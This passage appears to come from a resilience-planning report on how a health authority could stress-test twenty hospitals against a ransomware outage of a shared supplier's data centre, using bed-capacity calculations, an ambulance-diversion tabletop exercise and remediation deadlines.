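The formula assumes that diverted patients stay at least three days and that the working hospitals otherwise discharge as many people as they admit. It also treats all beds alike, although a free maternity bed is little use to a patient with a broken hip. The 26.2% diversion rate may be too low because it is an average that includes attacks with little or no disruption. If each failed hospital diverted half of its ambulance patients, the beds would run out in 12 hours.

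Past attacks could give the authority false confidence. McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals absorbed most of the displaced patients, and Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among patients already in those hospitals. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, by Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), reports that the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 80 British hospitals in 2017. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, by Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), still found no significant change in total activity across the National Health Service, although admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6%. In all these cases enough hospitals were still working to take the extra patients, but Level 3 removes more than half of the hospitals.

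Hospitals near one under attack can struggle even when there are enough beds. Straw and colleagues cite a study of such hospitals in which the share of cardiac-arrest patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. The study may have included few patients, since one such survivor in 22 would give 4.5%, but the fall is too large to ignore.

The authority can use the same formula to compare remedies at level 3.

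| Remedy | Free beds | Patients diverted a day | Days until full |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 120 | 1 |
| Failed hospitals practise working on paper and divert five patients a day each | 120 | 60 | 2 |
| Working hospitals postpone planned operations, freeing 20 beds each | 280 | 120 | 2.3 |
| Both | 280 | 60 | 4.7 |
| The supplier separates Hospitals 1–12 into two groups, and only one group fails | 210 | 60 | 3.5 |

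Paper drills and postponed operations would together get the region past three days, though neither would be enough alone. Splitting the data centre in two would also work, as long as the attacker couldn't get from one half into the other.

### An exercise on diverting ambulances

The calculation assumes ambulances go wherever a bed is free. To test this, the authority holds a half-day tabletop exercise with ambulance control, the hospitals' duty managers, the supplier and the national cyber agency. The control team treats the bed numbers and restoration times from the stress test as facts.

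The exercise begins at 7 a.m. on the first day of level 3. By 7.30, all 12 hospitals have asked to divert patients, and ambulance control has lost its list of free beds. Someone has to start phoning round to find beds, and someone has to decide which hospital gets the next one. At 9 a.m. the hospitals that are still working are about to start the day's planned operations. If nobody postpones these, the patients will fill beds that the region needs by evening.

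At 10 a.m. the supplier advises Hospitals 13–20 to switch off its program until it can rule out the same flaw. The advice may be sensible for each hospital, but if all eight follow it, the region has nowhere left to send patients. The players could keep four hospitals connected and four disconnected, switch all eight to paper in turn, or accept the risk. They may also find that nobody has the authority to make this decision.

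Observers record how long it takes to put one person in charge of beds, how many ambulances go to a full hospital, and how much longer stroke patients travel. The last measure matters most in rural areas. Straw and colleagues cite research showing that the distance to the nearest hospital not under attack was four to seven times greater for rural hospitals than for urban ones. The region could therefore exceed the 15-minute tolerance on the first morning, even with 100 beds still free on the other side of the region.

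### From findings to deadlines

Before the test, the authority publishes the action that each finding would trigger, so that hospitals know what an honest answer will lead to.

| Finding | Action | Illustrative deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance control can't see free beds without the data centre | Ambulance control sets up an hourly phone check with every hospital | 14 days |
| Restored records lack drugs or allergies | The hospital or supplier repairs the backup and repeats the check | 30 days |
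| Several hospitals rely on the same free beds | The authority replaces their separate agreements with one regional plan | 60 days |
| A hospital can't treat enough patients on paper | The hospital drills every shift in its emergency department | 90 days |
| The region's beds last less than three days | The authority sets a rule for postponing planned operations and repeats the calculation | 90 days |
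| Nobody has the power to direct ambulances or beds across the region | The government gives one official that power | Six months |
| One failure can stop more than six hospitals | The supplier separates its systems | 18 months, or the next contract if sooner |

ENISA recommends regular progress reports over strict enforcement, which suits hospitals because a fine would take money from patient care. If a small hospital misses a deadline, the authority should first find out whether it needs an engineer or a new server. ENISA's example ends with the government funding hospitals to protect against ransomware and replace old systems. The authority can be stricter with the supplier, for instance by writing penalties into its next contract. Inspectors return unannounced after a year, as in the staggered study of banks, to check whether the repairs have lasted.

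### Where the design is weakest

The test counts patients without a bed, but it can't predict how many of them would die. If the twelve failed hospitals had 3,000 patients at the start and the death rate rose by 1.27 percentage points, there would be 38 extra deaths, or between about 12 and 64 allowing for statistical uncertainty alone. The 1.27-point estimate comes from Medicare patients, and mostly from attacks that left neighbouring hospitals free to help. It covers people already in hospital, not the 240 who couldn't find a bed. The authority should use the figure of 38 deaths as a reason to act, not as a forecast.

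Better data will be hard to collect. Straw and colleagues point out that staff normally report harm through the computers that an attack disables, and that some staff said fear for their jobs had discouraged them from reporting problems. One study compared patients in years with and without an attack and found no difference in deaths or length of stay, but a rise lasting two weeks could easily go unnoticed in yearly averages. The authority could give every ward a paper form for recording delays and injuries, and test it during the drills.

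Small hospitals may not have the staff to take part properly. If the questionnaire and drills took 60 hours of technical work, a hospital with two computer specialists would lose most of a week's maintenance. But leaving small hospitals out would be a mistake. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack* (Neprash, McGlave and colleagues, 2024) found that admissions fell by 14.7% at rural hospitals and 16.9% at urban ones in the first week of an attack. The authority could send its own engineers to help with the test and ask small hospitals only the questions that affect the regional calculation.

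The supplier may refuse to take part, and the authority might have no legal power to insist. The authority then couldn't check how quickly the supplier would restore the records of Hospitals 1–12, or whether it could help four hospitals at a time. The 20 hospitals could jointly demand participation when they renew their contracts, but the supplier knows how hard it would be for them to leave. In the meantime, the authority can run level 3 with a pessimistic guess of two hospitals at a time, which would double the longest wait to 18 days. It can also ask each hospital to save its own copy of patients' drugs, allergies and appointments every night, in a form that staff can read and print without the supplier's program.
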